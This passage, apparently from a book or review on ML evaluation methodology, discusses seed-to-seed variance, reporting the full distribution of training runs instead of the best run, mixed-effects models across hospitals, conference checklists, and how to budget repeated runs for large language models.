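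A comparison of two methods depends on how much the gap between them varies from hospital to hospital. In *Auditing Medical Vision–Language Models on Chest Radiographs*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected more than 345,000 predictions at three institutions and compared ways for a hospital to estimate how often a model's answers agree with the hospital's own labels. Methods that relied mainly on local labels did better than methods that pooled data across institutions, but mostly at one site, and an analysis that treated each institution as a cluster did not confirm the advantage. As with three pairs of runs, a two-sided permutation test on three institutions cannot give a p-value below 0.25.

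Knopov and Shvai similarly argue that resampling examples can show how a result might change on other examples from the same benchmark. Showing whether the result holds on other benchmarks requires data from several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks vary.

### Bootstrap or mixed-effects model

A tester could extend the Multi-Bootstrap to resample hospitals too. With three hospitals, the interval for the mean would be 70 to 80%, which is too narrow for the same reason as an interval from three runs.

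The alternative is a mixed-effects model, which adds a fixed quantity, such as the gap between two methods, to the random effects of runs and hospitals described earlier. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) recommends these models because they can support conclusions beyond the particular models trained and can include how the effects of training choices depend on properties of the data. *A brief introduction to mixed effects modelling and multi-model inference in ecology* explains that treating groups as random also allows predictions for groups outside the dataset.

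The model still has only three hospitals from which to estimate how much hospitals vary. *Fixed or random?* found that with fewer than five groups, estimates of this variance are biased toward zero. If the estimate is zero, the model treats all hospitals as identical. With three hospitals, the estimate is zero about 39% of the time when real differences contribute as much variance to the hospital averages as noise does, and about 9% of the time when they contribute ten times as much. Thousands of images therefore make a zero estimate unlikely, but the estimate still has only two degrees of freedom.

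Opinions differ on how much this harms the comparison of methods. Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, found in simulations that having few groups had little influence on the estimates of fixed effects or their uncertainty. But *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* found that with six clusters, mixed-effects models without a small-sample correction gave false positives about 8.5% of the time instead of 5%. In those trials, each cluster receives only one treatment, so differences between clusters affect the comparison directly. A developer can test both methods at every hospital, which cancels out any difficulty that affects both methods equally. But if the gap between the methods varies from hospital to hospital, having few hospitals can still raise the false positive rate.

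For three hospitals, I would use a mixed-effects model with a small-sample correction if the number of images or runs varies between them. If the data are balanced and there are many runs, a t interval on the three hospital averages gives much the same answer and is easier to check. Either interval will usually be too wide to support a claim about hospitals in general. The developer can instead treat the three hospitals as fixed, report each one separately and limit the claim to them. More runs and images do make that answer more precise.

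## Reporting the whole distribution instead of the best run

Many developers who train a model several times publish the highest score. That score depends on the number of runs as well as on the training procedure, so adding runs tends to raise it even if the procedure stays the same.

### How the best score rises with the number of runs

If a share F(x) of all runs score x or lower, the best of n independent runs scores x or lower with probability F(x)ⁿ. For the invented tumor classifiers, with a mean of 73% and a spread of 7.1 points, a single run has an 8% chance of scoring above 83%, while the best of ten runs has a 56% chance.

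If scores are normally distributed, the expected best score of n runs is the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation that depends only on n. *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst, 2018) gives multiples of 1.163 for five runs and 1.539 for ten.

| Runs | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean | Expected best tumor classifier |
|---|---|---|
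| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 77% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 81% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 86% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 91% |

If two developers used the same procedure, one would therefore report about 81% after five runs and the other 91% after a hundred. Bajgar and colleagues add that nobody can refute a best score, because one run still reached 91% however many replications fall short of it.

### Picard's 10,000 seeds

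In the best-known demonstration, *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds, for 30 seconds per run. Accuracy averaged 90.02% with a spread of 0.23 points, but individual runs ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%. Many computer-vision researchers would have considered that 1.82-point difference a significant improvement.

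The best seed was 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. A bell curve would put the best of 10,000 runs about 3.9 above it, so the number of runs is enough to explain the top score. Picard also trained 500 models for twice as long and found that the spread stopped shrinking once accuracy leveled off, which he took as a sign that some seeds are intrinsically better. That doesn't follow, because at 90% accuracy a test set of 10,000 images can by itself produce a spread of up to 0.3 points. Jordan later found that lucky seeds lose their advantage on other images after long training.

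Picard's warning about publication is more convincing. Major vision conferences received more than 10,000 submissions a year, and reviewers favor high scores, so the published results would include many lucky runs even if every team trained only once. A team that repeatedly adjusts its settings and keeps whatever scores higher is also trying new random choices, even if unintentionally.

### Expected best performance at a given budget

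Developers need to search for good hyperparameters, and they will use the best result they find. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed that developers plot the expected best validation score against the number of trials instead of reporting a single maximum. Readers can then compare two methods at the same number of trials, even if one developer ran 20 and the other 200.

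The calculation uses the trials the developer has already run. If P̂(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower, the expected best of n trials is

Σ v × [P̂(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P̂(V < v)ⁿ],

summed over the distinct scores. Suppose five trials scored 64, 70, 72, 76 and 83%. For n = 2, the chance that the best is 76% is (4/5)² − (3/5)², or 28%. Doing the same for each score and adding up gives an expected best of 76.5%.

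Tang, Lee and colleagues (*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, 2020) showed that this estimate tends to be too low. The formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice, but a real search would not repeat a trial. Averaging the best score over the ten possible pairs of different trials removes the bias and gives 77.4%.

Dodge and colleagues found that which model performed best often depended on the number of hyperparameter trials. On a sentiment task, logistic regression had higher expected accuracy than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but lower with more. They also estimated that matching one published reading-comprehension score would take 55 trials, or 18 days on a GPU, although the original paper did not report a hyperparameter search.

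The curve is itself an estimate, and it can be wrong when the search is small. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, took two samples of 25 trials from the same pair of text classifiers. The second classifier appeared to eventually overtake the first in one sample but not in the other. They propose putting a confidence band around the curve. To build it, they bound the share of single trials that score below each value, then raise both bounds to the power n to get bounds for the best of n trials. If between 60% and 90% of trials score below 80%, the chance that the best of five does so is between 8% and 59%.

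The method requires independent trials, as in random search, and its result depends on the range of settings searched. The usual curve also shows only validation scores, so a procedure can look excellent on it and still fail at a new hospital.

### Three ways to use the best run

Choosing the best of several runs can be sensible or misleading, depending on which data the developer uses to choose and what they then claim.

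Suppose the developer trains ten tumor classifiers and scores each on 100 images from a new hospital. If the runs fail on unrelated images, test-set noise has a standard deviation of about 4.4 points, so the observed standard deviation of 7.1 points implies a true one of 5.5. The best of the ten scores will average 84%, but the model with that score will have a true accuracy of only about 80%, because its high score is probably due partly to chance.

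| What the developer does | Reported | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the best run as typical of the procedure | 84% | 73% |
| Chooses a run on the stress test and reports the same score for that model | 84% | 80% |
| Chooses a run on 100 images and reports its score on fresh ones | 80% | 80% |

Only the last of these is sound. The developer can honestly say that training ten models and keeping the one that does best on such images gives about 80% at this hospital. To compare this result with another method, the developer then has to give that method ten attempts too.

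A paper can report the mean correctly and still base its claims on the best run. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, Lee, Gual-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a detector for the parasite that causes Chagas disease with five seeds. The AUROC averaged 0.934, with a spread of 0.019, and they give this average as the expected performance. But their detailed results come from the run with the highest test AUROC, 0.961. They conclude that the detector beat an earlier one on every reported measure except recall. The earlier detector's AUROC was 0.942, which is below the best run but above the average. The comparison is also loose because the earlier study scored candidate parasites individually instead of whole images.

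### Why ordinary validation cannot find the robust run

A developer without labeled images from the new hospital might choose the run with the best in-distribution validation score. Bajgar and colleagues derived what this achieves. If validation and test scores follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ, the chosen run's expected test score is

mean + ρ × spread × cₙ,

where cₙ is the multiple from the first table. If ρ is zero, the choice gains nothing, because picking by an unrelated number is the same as picking at random.

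| Correlation with the stress test | Best of 10 by validation | Best of 100 by validation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 74% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 77% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 82% | 87% |

When only the seed varies, a model's scores on two datasets are often weakly correlated. Bajgar and colleagues measured correlations of 0.10 and 0.18 between validation and test scores for two networks, even though the validation and test data came from the same source. When they also varied one network's hyperparameters, the correlation rose to 0.83, because bad settings are easy to distinguish from good ones on validation data. Under shift, Jordan's ImageNet runs had correlations below 0.1 for nearly every pair of test sets, and in Ginjala and colleagues' experiment, the speech model with the best in-distribution score did worst on Common Voice.

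A held-out shifted set can do better. In the tumor example, scores on 100 extra images from the new hospital would have a correlation of about 0.6 with scores on the stress test. Images from a different hospital might still help if its shift is similar. For example, scores on Jordan's renditions and sketches had a correlation of nearly 0.4.

The benefit is largest when runs fall into clusters. If one run in five fails at the new hospital and validation can't detect it, the chosen run has a 20% chance of failing there, no matter how many models the developer trains. If the developer chooses among five runs using a shifted set that exposes the failure, that chance falls to 0.03%, since all five would have to fail.

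The correlation can also be negative, as with the BERT models that did better on one HANS shortcut and worse on another. Ten runs are too few to check the correlation, because even if they show none, the 95% interval extends from about −0.6 to 0.6. The developer therefore needs to measure the selected model on a third dataset that plays no part in the selection.

### The user receives only one model

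The strongest objection to reporting the whole distribution is that a user, such as a hospital, installs only one set of weights, so the developer should test those weights thoroughly and ignore the other runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* is a good example. Its classifier withholds uncertain answers, and the paper counts how many errors fall among the withheld ones. All results come from a single run, but that count is exact for this model. More seeds would show only whether similarly trained classifiers behave the same way.

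The objection is correct for a fixed model and a behavior that the test measures, but not for a claim about a method. The same paper reports that combining several networks raised the Dice score for outlining tumors by 0.02, and notes that seed variation alone could produce a difference of that size.

It also fails when a supplier retrains the classifier without stress testing each new model, because the hospital no longer uses the model that was tested last year.

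Extra runs can reveal a problem in behavior that nobody has thought to test, but they can't rule one out. If two runs label 20% of a new hospital's unlabeled images differently, at least one of them is wrong on each of those images, so their error rates average at least 10%. But all 100 BERT models gave the same wrong answers on many passive sentences, and comparing those answers would not have revealed the errors. For untested behavior, better stress tests are usually more useful than extra runs.

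### One set of runs, several summaries

Suppose 20 runs score as follows at a new hospital: 44, 45, 48, 81, 82, 82, 83, 83, 84, 84, 85, 85, 85, 86, 86, 86, 87, 87, 88 and 89%. Three runs failed and the rest did well.

| Summary | Value | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ± standard deviation | 79 ± 14.5 | No run scored between 48 and 81% |
| Mean ± standard error | 79 ± 3.2 | Looks precise and hides the failures |
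| Range | 44 to 89 | Doesn't show whether one run failed or ten |
| Interquartile mean | 84.3 | Ignores the failures completely |
| Best run | 89 | Rises with the number of runs |

The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the scores, here the sixth to the fifteenth. It resists outliers, which makes it useful for describing a typical run. But it would still be 84.3% whether the three failed runs had scored 0% or 80%, so a hospital worried about failures should not rely on it.

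Picard recommended reporting the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. That is better than reporting one number, but the minimum and maximum are hard to interpret without the number of runs, and readers could not tell from these four statistics that, for example, exactly three runs failed.

Authors also need to say which formula they used for the standard deviation. The sum of squared deviations can be divided by n or by n − 1, and *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026) points out that with three seeds, dividing by n − 1 gives a standard deviation 1.22 times as large.

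### What to put in the report

A short table can give readers what they need. For the 20 runs above, it might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Runs | 20 started, 20 finished |
| Scores | All 20, in a file with each run's answer to every test image |
| Varied between runs | Starting weights, data order, augmentation |
| Held fixed | Training images, and hyperparameters from one search of 40 trials |
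| Failed runs | 3 below 60%, a threshold set in advance |
| Excluded runs | None |
| Median | 84.5% (95% interval 82 to 86%) |
| 10% quantile | Between 45 and 48% in this sample |
| Failure rate | 15% (95% interval 3 to 38%) |
| Source of the intervals | Variation between runs, on one fixed set of test images |

The 10% quantile is only a rough estimate, since a tolerance bound for it would take 29 runs.

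The rule for excluding runs can change the result more than the choice of summary statistic. Dropping the three failed runs would turn 79 ± 14.5 into 84.9 ± 2.2. A developer may reasonably restart a run that stopped because of a power cut, but a run whose training loss exploded is different because the training procedure caused the failure. The report can leave out such runs if the developer would discard them in practice, provided that the rule uses only information available before the stress test and applies equally to every method, and that the report states how many runs were discarded.

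A plot with one point per run makes the two clusters obvious. Box plots are a common alternative. *Beyond Accuracy*, a comparison of glaucoma detectors, used them to show that some models with competitive averages varied widely between seeds. But with five runs, a box plot uses five summary numbers to describe five scores, so plotting the scores is simpler.

Publishing every run also lets other researchers investigate new questions. Knopov and Shvai could check their run-count formula on 1,000 real CIFAR-10 models because another team had published the models. When they recomputed the predictions for each image, accuracy matched the released figures for 999 models and differed by one image for the other.

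### What conferences and medical guidelines ask for

The 2026 checklist from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asks authors whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should state which source of variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show the standard deviation or the standard error. They should also avoid symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as 108%, which is two standard deviations above the mean in the clustered example.

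Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason, and the checklist offers computing cost as an example. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) answers "no" and explains that repeated training exceeds its budget. It adds that evaluation is consistent across reruns, but rerunning an evaluation doesn't show how a second training run would turn out. Authors may also answer "yes" when their error bars reflect only the choice of test images, not differences between training runs.

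Eve and colleagues state that each seed redraws the data, the splits and the training randomness. They also report that in simulations with 50 seeds, their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 90.0% of the time.

Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, considers it reasonable to ask whether a result is stable, but objects to the statistical requirements that NeurIPS added in 2023 and 2024. A plot of all the scores shows whether a result is stable without much statistics.

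Other venues ask for different details:

- ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, used for language-processing papers, asks authors to make clear whether a result is a single run, an average or the maximum over several seeds. It also tells them to report tuning experiments that they stopped early or that didn't lead to the best result.
- IJCAI, a general AI conference, asks in 2026 for the number and range of hyperparameter values tried and the rule for choosing among them.
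- AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist*, in its 2023 edition, asks for the number of runs behind each result and for more than an average or median.

Neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review sets a minimum number of runs or asks for a low quantile or failure rate.

Medical rules focus more on test data and exact replication. The US Food and Drug Administration requires confidence intervals with performance estimates for AI medical devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). That paper studies intervals for the uncertainty from a finite test set. *Guidance for manuscript submissions testing the use of generative AI*, published in December 2025 for systematic reviews, requires authors to document their seeds and where randomness enters. *Deep learning for cardiovascular disease*, a 2026 review, recommends seed reporting as a minimum standard. Of the 69 studies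 it covered, 58% reported fixed seeds, which only help others repeat the same run, and just 12 tested their models on data from other institutions.

### How many papers comply

The available audits mostly cover earlier papers. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference. Only 10% reported a distribution of scores, and 10% reported the number of hyperparameter trials.

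The most detailed figures come from MICCAI, a medical-imaging conference whose own checklist asks for a measure of variation. *Confidence intervals uncovered* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2024) examined all 221 of the conference's 2023 papers on outlining organs or tumors. Of these, 54.8% reported no variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. Among papers that gave a standard deviation, 61.7% did not explain how it was calculated, so readers could not tell whether it measured variation across images, patients or training runs. Yet 83.3% of the papers claimed to outperform earlier methods. Christodoulou and colleagues also audited 347 papers from the same conference and found significance tests in only 13% of classification papers and 10% of outlining papers.

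More recently, *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) observed that papers on search systems often give an average over seeds without its variance. None of these audits measures compliance with the 2026 checklists. The MICCAI figures probably overstate how often authors report variation between training runs, because they also count variation between test images.

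## What repeated runs cost for large models and how to spend them

NeurIPS accepts heavy computing requirements as a reason for leaving out error bars. This is a weak reason for a small image classifier, since Picard's 10,000 runs took about 83 hours of computing, but it can be a good one for a large language model, because a second run doubles the computing needed for pretraining.

### The price of one more run

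Sellam and colleagues estimate that each MultiBERTs pretraining run took about 1,728 hours on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, or about 43,200 TPU-hours for all 25 runs. Fine-tuning took far less compute, about 208 GPU-hours and 8 TPU-hours for each pretrained model, including a search over learning rates and five repeats of each task.

BERT is small by current standards. In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion weights. One run of their 3-billion-weight model on 21 billion tokens took almost three days on 16 A100 GPUs, or about 1,136 GPU-hours, which would cost about $2,300 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

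Differences between runs can still be large at this scale. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, reports that changing the starting weights or data order can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4% in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens. A 2% difference between two methods run once each may therefore be due to chance. The most expensive multi-seed project that van der Wal and colleagues list is a 2024 set of ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights each.

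Pretraining compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the number of tokens, so we can scale the 1,136 hours to estimate the time for other projects. The other figures in this table are rough estimates made this way, and are probably too low for the smallest models, which use GPUs less efficiently.

| Training run | Weights | Tokens | A100-hours per run |
|---|---|---|---|
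| Largest PolyPythias model | 410 million | 300 billion | 2,200 |
| Yamaguchi and colleagues, 3B model | 3 billion | 21 billion | 1,136 |
| Allen-Zhu | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 2,300 |
| Llama 2 repeats | 7 billion | 210 billion | 27,000 |
| Hypothetical longer run | 7 billion | 10 trillion | 1.3 million |

By the same estimate, the 45 new PolyPythias runs took a total of about 33,000 GPU-hours, and the ten Llama 2 runs took about 265,000. A single repeat of the hypothetical run in the last row would cost about $2.5 million.

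Even a well-funded project may be able to repeat only a few of its runs. Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 1.07 trillion tokens on their experiments with 3-billion-weight models and say that more runs were beyond their capacity. They ran one comparison with three seeds, training both the baseline and the new method with each. The two additional seeds required four extra runs, which used about 84 billion tokens, or 8% of the total.

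### Splitting a budget between pretraining and fine-tuning

When a procedure has an expensive stage and a cheap one, the developer has to decide how many times to repeat each. Suppose a developer pretrains P models and fine-tunes each one k times. Let c_pre and c_fine be the costs of one run of each stage, and V_pre and V_fine their variance components. The total cost is

P(c_pre + k·c_fine),

and the squared standard error of the procedure's mean is

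(V_pre + V_fine/k)/P.

Multiplying the two removes P and leaves a quantity to minimize:

V_pre·c_pre + V_fine·c_fine + k·V_pre·c_fine + V_fine·c_pre/k.

Only the last two terms depend on k. One rises with k and the other falls, and their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

k = √((c_pre/c_fine) × (V_fine/V_pre)).

If this comes out below 1, the developer should fine-tune each pretrained model once.

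In an invented example, pretraining costs as much as 100 fine-tuning runs. Pretraining contributes a standard deviation of 4 points to results at a new hospital, and fine-tuning contributes 2 points. The variances are 16 and 4, so the most efficient number of fine-tuning runs per pretraining run is k = √(100 × 4/16) = 5. The table shows options for a budget equal to the cost of 1,050 fine-tuning runs.

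| Pretrained models | Fine-tuning runs of each | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 950 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 425 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 110 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.3 |

A rough guess at the two variances is enough to choose k, because using half or twice the best value raises the squared error by only about 2% for the same budget.

The design in the first row is dangerous because all 950 scores contain the same pretraining effect. The developer would see a spread of only 2 points and, treating the runs as independent, report a standard error of 0.06 instead of 4.0. No number of fine-tuning runs can show how much scores vary between pretrained models. Two pretrained models give a very imprecise estimate of that variation, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 32 times the observed standard deviation.

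The real costs of the MultiBERTs can be used to check the formula. The 208 GPU-hours covered five repeats on each of eight language tasks, so one repeat, including its search over four learning rates, took about 5 GPU-hours. If TPU-hours and GPU-hours cost the same, pretraining cost about 330 times as much as one repeat. Knopov and Shvai put pretraining's share of the variance at 38% on two of the tasks. With that share, the formula gives 23 fine-tuning repeats per pretrained model for a study of one task. When eight tasks share each pretrained model, it gives about eight repeats per task, fairly close to the five that Sellam and colleagues used.

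That 38% comes from ordinary test sets. If pretraining contributes more of the variance under shift, as the HANS results suggest, the best number of fine-tuning repeats is lower. At the 90% that Yang and Park's stress test implies, the best number would be about six for a single task. The formula applies only to estimating the mean. Measuring the spread between pretrained models, or finding rare bad ones, takes more pretrained models and fewer repeats of each.

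A hospital that downloads one public model and fine-tunes it every year needs to repeat only the fine-tuning, because all its future models will share the same pretraining run.

### Late checkpoints

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. Scores usually vary from one checkpoint to the next, and measuring this variation takes no extra training, so it is a tempting substitute for the spread between runs.

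Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) give the best evidence, in *Signal and Noise*, that score variation between the last checkpoints of one run can substitute for variation between runs. They trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the last checkpoints also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order.

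These correlations are across benchmarks, so they show that checkpoint wobble can identify the noisy benchmarks, but not that it is as large as the spread between runs. If three benchmarks had wobbles of 1, 2 and 3 points and spreads between runs of 3, 6 and 9 points, the R² would be 1, but a developer who used the wobble as the spread would plan for a ninth of the runs needed.

Yamaguchi and colleagues' repeated comparison allows a direct check. They studied pre-pretraining, a short warm-up on artificial sequences before the model trains on ordinary text. In their main version, the sequences are interleaved pairs of brackets. For each of three seeds, they averaged the warm-up's effect over six late checkpoints. The last column of this table shows how much those averages differed between seeds.

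| Effect of the warm-up on | Standard deviation between checkpoints | Spread across three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average, in points | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| BLiMP, a grammar test, in points | 1.0 to 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Loss when repeating an earlier list of nouns | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Averaging removes much of the wobble, which helps explain why the spread is smaller than the wobble in the first two rows. In the last row, the spread is about twice the wobble. Three seeds give only rough estimates, but a single factor for converting between wobble and spread is unlikely to fit all three measures.

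The last row also shows how checkpoints from a single run could mislead a developer. Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if its mean exceeds its standard deviation across checkpoints. With the first seed, the warm-up reduced the loss by 0.073, about three times that standard deviation. With the second seed, the loss rose by 0.014, and with the third it fell by 0.040. The 95% interval for the average effect runs from a reduction of 0.14 to an increase of 0.08. The effect is probably real, because the loss also fell in all 12 combinations of model size and training data that they tried. But a developer with only the first run's checkpoints would have greatly overestimated how precisely that run had measured it.

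Averaging checkpoints is still worth doing. On BLiMP, the effect at the final checkpoint had the opposite sign from the six-checkpoint average in 6 of the 12 combinations. In one case, an apparent gain of 2.9 points became a loss of 0.3 after averaging.

Neither study compared the variation between a run's late checkpoints with the spread between runs on a test of distribution shift, where there is more reason to distrust the first as an estimate of the second. Late checkpoints all come from the same training run, so if that run has settled on a shortcut, its last 20 checkpoints will probably all use it. Their close agreement won't show how runs that settled on a different shortcut behave.

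### Smaller models

A developer who can afford only one large run may be able to train dozens of small models, which can work well for choosing between training datasets. Heineman and colleagues used models with 60 million to 750 million weights to predict how 25 datasets would rank at 1 billion weights. The predictions were better on benchmarks where differences between models were large relative to the variation between checkpoints. But the experiment tested only whether averages keep their order as models grow, and a small model's spread across runs may not match a large one's.

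Instability in large models may not appear in smaller ones. The two PolyPythias runs that failed were both at the largest size, and none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes failed. In Jordan's experiments, BERT-Large had nearly 100 times the true variance of BERT-Base on the same task.

They can also exaggerate it. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) retested a claim that pre-pretraining saves 33% of training tokens, which was based on one run of a 1-billion-weight model. They trained smaller models in six languages, with three seeds per setup. For the smallest models, they compared 48 combinations of natural language, artificial language and tokenizer. Pre-pretraining helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether it helped depended on the seed.

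If the warm-up had no effect and the comparisons were independent, about 6 combinations would show three gains, 6 would show three losses and 36 would be mixed. The warm-up therefore seems to help on average, and for English it helped consistently in 7 of 8 combinations. But in a mixed combination, a single run could have suggested either that the warm-up helps or that it hurts.

Yamaguchi and colleagues trained models with 3 billion weights using three seeds, and the benchmark gain was much steadier, at about 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Their runs were also about 30 times as long and used batches 16 times as large, which makes each training step less noisy. The two teams measured different outcomes, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that short runs of small models can make a method look less reliable than it is.

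Van der Wal and colleagues tried to use small models to recognize bad large runs. They summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance, then fitted a model that divides training into five phases. Phases fitted to the 31-million-weight runs accounted for 97% of the variance in final performance across the 410-million-weight runs. The result is weaker evidence than the 97% suggests, because the regression had five inputs and only ten runs, two of them extreme. The method also needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so stopping a bad run then would save at most 16% of its compute.

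Allen-Zhu avoids much of the noise by training small models on artificial tasks that each isolate one skill, such as following a chain of links. This is a sensible way to compare network designs with little compute. But Allen-Zhu deliberately gives little weight to how models handle inputs longer than those in training, partly because the results depend on the random seed. Longer inputs are a distribution shift, so choosing stable tasks saves runs by leaving out the behavior that a stress test would measure.

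### Borrowing runs or spreads from earlier projects

Public collections of repeated runs let a tester study a new stress test without training anything. They include the 25 MultiBERTs, the 50 PolyPythias, the 20 models from *Signal and Noise*, and ten GPT-2 models from 2021 that van der Wal and colleagues list. Scores from such a collection describe the old training procedure, so a large spread among the MultiBERTs shows that a test can expose differences between runs, but not that a newer model will vary as much. The MultiBERTs are the best documented under shift, since Sellam and colleagues tested them on HANS and Winogender. Researchers have so far tested the PolyPythias mostly on ordinary benchmarks.

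A developer can also pool spreads from their own earlier projects. Suppose ten such projects, each with three runs, had similar spreads that pool to 3 points. Single runs of two new methods would then have to differ by about 8.9 points (2.09 × √2 × 3) to be significant at the 5% level. With three runs of each new method and the same pooled spread, the threshold would fall to 5.1 points.

This assumes that the new methods vary as much as the old ones did, which is risky under shift. In WILDS, the spread was about eight times as large on the tumor images as on the product reviews, so a developer who used the review spread to plan the tumor experiment would underestimate the number of runs by a factor of 64. Reusing an earlier spread is therefore safest for repeated versions of one recipe on one stress test.

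Another option is to make the procedure less variable. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) found that a model with its weights stored in 4 bits had about a third of the spread of the 16-bit version. This reduced the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7, but the claim then applies only to the 4-bit version.

### Why adding seeds until p < 0.05 fails

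Without a correction, the false-positive rate rises when researchers train a few models with each method, test for a difference, and train more only if the result isn't significant. This procedure is natural when every run is expensive.

Suppose two methods are equally good. The developer tests them after five runs each and, if p is above 0.05, adds five more runs of each and tests all ten. The first test gives a false positive 5% of the time, and the second raises the total to about 8.3%. The total stays below 10% because the second test reuses the first five runs. It reaches 14% with five tests after equal batches of runs, 19% with ten, and 25% with twenty. These figures assume the spread across runs is known. A developer who could afford to keep adding runs and testing would eventually get p < 0.05, even for identical methods.

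A group-sequential design avoids this by fixing the number of tests in advance and using a stricter threshold for each. Medical researchers use such designs to end a trial early when a treatment clearly works. The table shows two standard versions for three tests, both of which keep the overall false-positive rate at about 5%.

| Runs per method | Pocock threshold | O'Brien-Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|
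| 6 | p < 0.022 | p < 0.0005 |
| 12 | p < 0.022 | p < 0.014 |
| 18 | p < 0.022 | p < 0.045 |

Pocock's version makes it easier to stop early but harder to reach significance at the end. The O'Brien-Fleming version stops early only for a very clear difference and loses almost no power. For a true gap of one standard deviation, an ordinary comparison needs 17 runs per method. The O'Brien-Fleming design may need 18 but uses about 15 on average. For a gap of two standard deviations, the average falls to about 11.

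The choice of test also affects whether an experiment can stop early. With six runs per method, a two-sided permutation test can't give a p-value below 0.002, so it can never meet the first O'Brien-Fleming threshold. A t-test can meet it, if the test's assumptions hold.

The developer can also stop early when the new method looks hopeless. This can't create a false positive, but it can miss a real improvement. For expensive models, it may save more than stopping early when the method looks successful.

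A comparison that stops early tends to overstate the gap between methods, because it stops when the runs happen to favor one method strongly. The developer should therefore say that the design was sequential and adjust the confidence interval. Training in batches also takes longer when there are enough GPUs to train all the models at once. At three days per run, three batches take nine days instead of three.

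### When one run is enough

Verma argues that a single seed is sometimes defensible, citing an example from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model accepts or rejects them. The number of drafted tokens the large model accepted in a row varied little between prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.082, and results at different sampling temperatures were within 1.6 percentage points of each other. Verma concluded that the estimate was accurate to about 2 points without a second seed.

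This is good evidence about that drafting model. Verma also argues that such agreement within a trial shows that seeds must differ little, which doesn't follow. A tester could measure one BERT model's accuracy on a HANS subcategory very precisely, and a model from another training run could still score 60 points higher. The book's examples are more defensible. Verma accepts single-seed results for acceptance length and for speed, if the tester repeats the measurement, but rejects them for a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning and for any claim that a method is stable.

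The same distinction works for stress tests. Suppose a developer has trained one large model and it scores 71% at a new hospital.

| Claim | Does one run support it? |
|---|---|
| This model scores 71% at this hospital | Yes, with an interval for the choice of images |
| The procedure can produce a model that scores 71% | Yes, allowing for test-set noise |
| The procedure averages about 71% | Only with a reliable spread from earlier runs |
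| The procedure rarely fails | No |
| The procedure beats a rival that scored 69% in one run | Only if both spreads are known to be below about 0.7 points |

The second claim is useful because one bad model is enough to disprove that a procedure never fails. A single success is much weaker evidence that the procedure is reliable, since the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 95%.

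Researchers can also spread single runs across many conditions. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared models with and without the warm-up at three sizes and on four data mixtures, usually with one seed. The benchmark average was higher with the warm-up in 11 of the 12 combinations. If the warm-up made no difference and the combinations were independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time. This is good evidence that the warm-up helps across such conditions, but the results can't establish whether it helps in any particular one. Independence is also doubtful if models of the same size shared starting weights.

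Riazhskykh and colleagues recommend repeating at least some experiments. Which ones matters, because the most impressive result is also the most likely to have benefited from luck. At 3 billion weights, Yamaguchi and colleagues reran the data mixture with the largest gain, using two new seeds. Both gave almost the same gain as the first, so luck does not explain that result. The spread they measured there may not apply to other mixtures. On one of these, the benchmark effect varied more than twice as much between checkpoints, and they trained only one pair of models.
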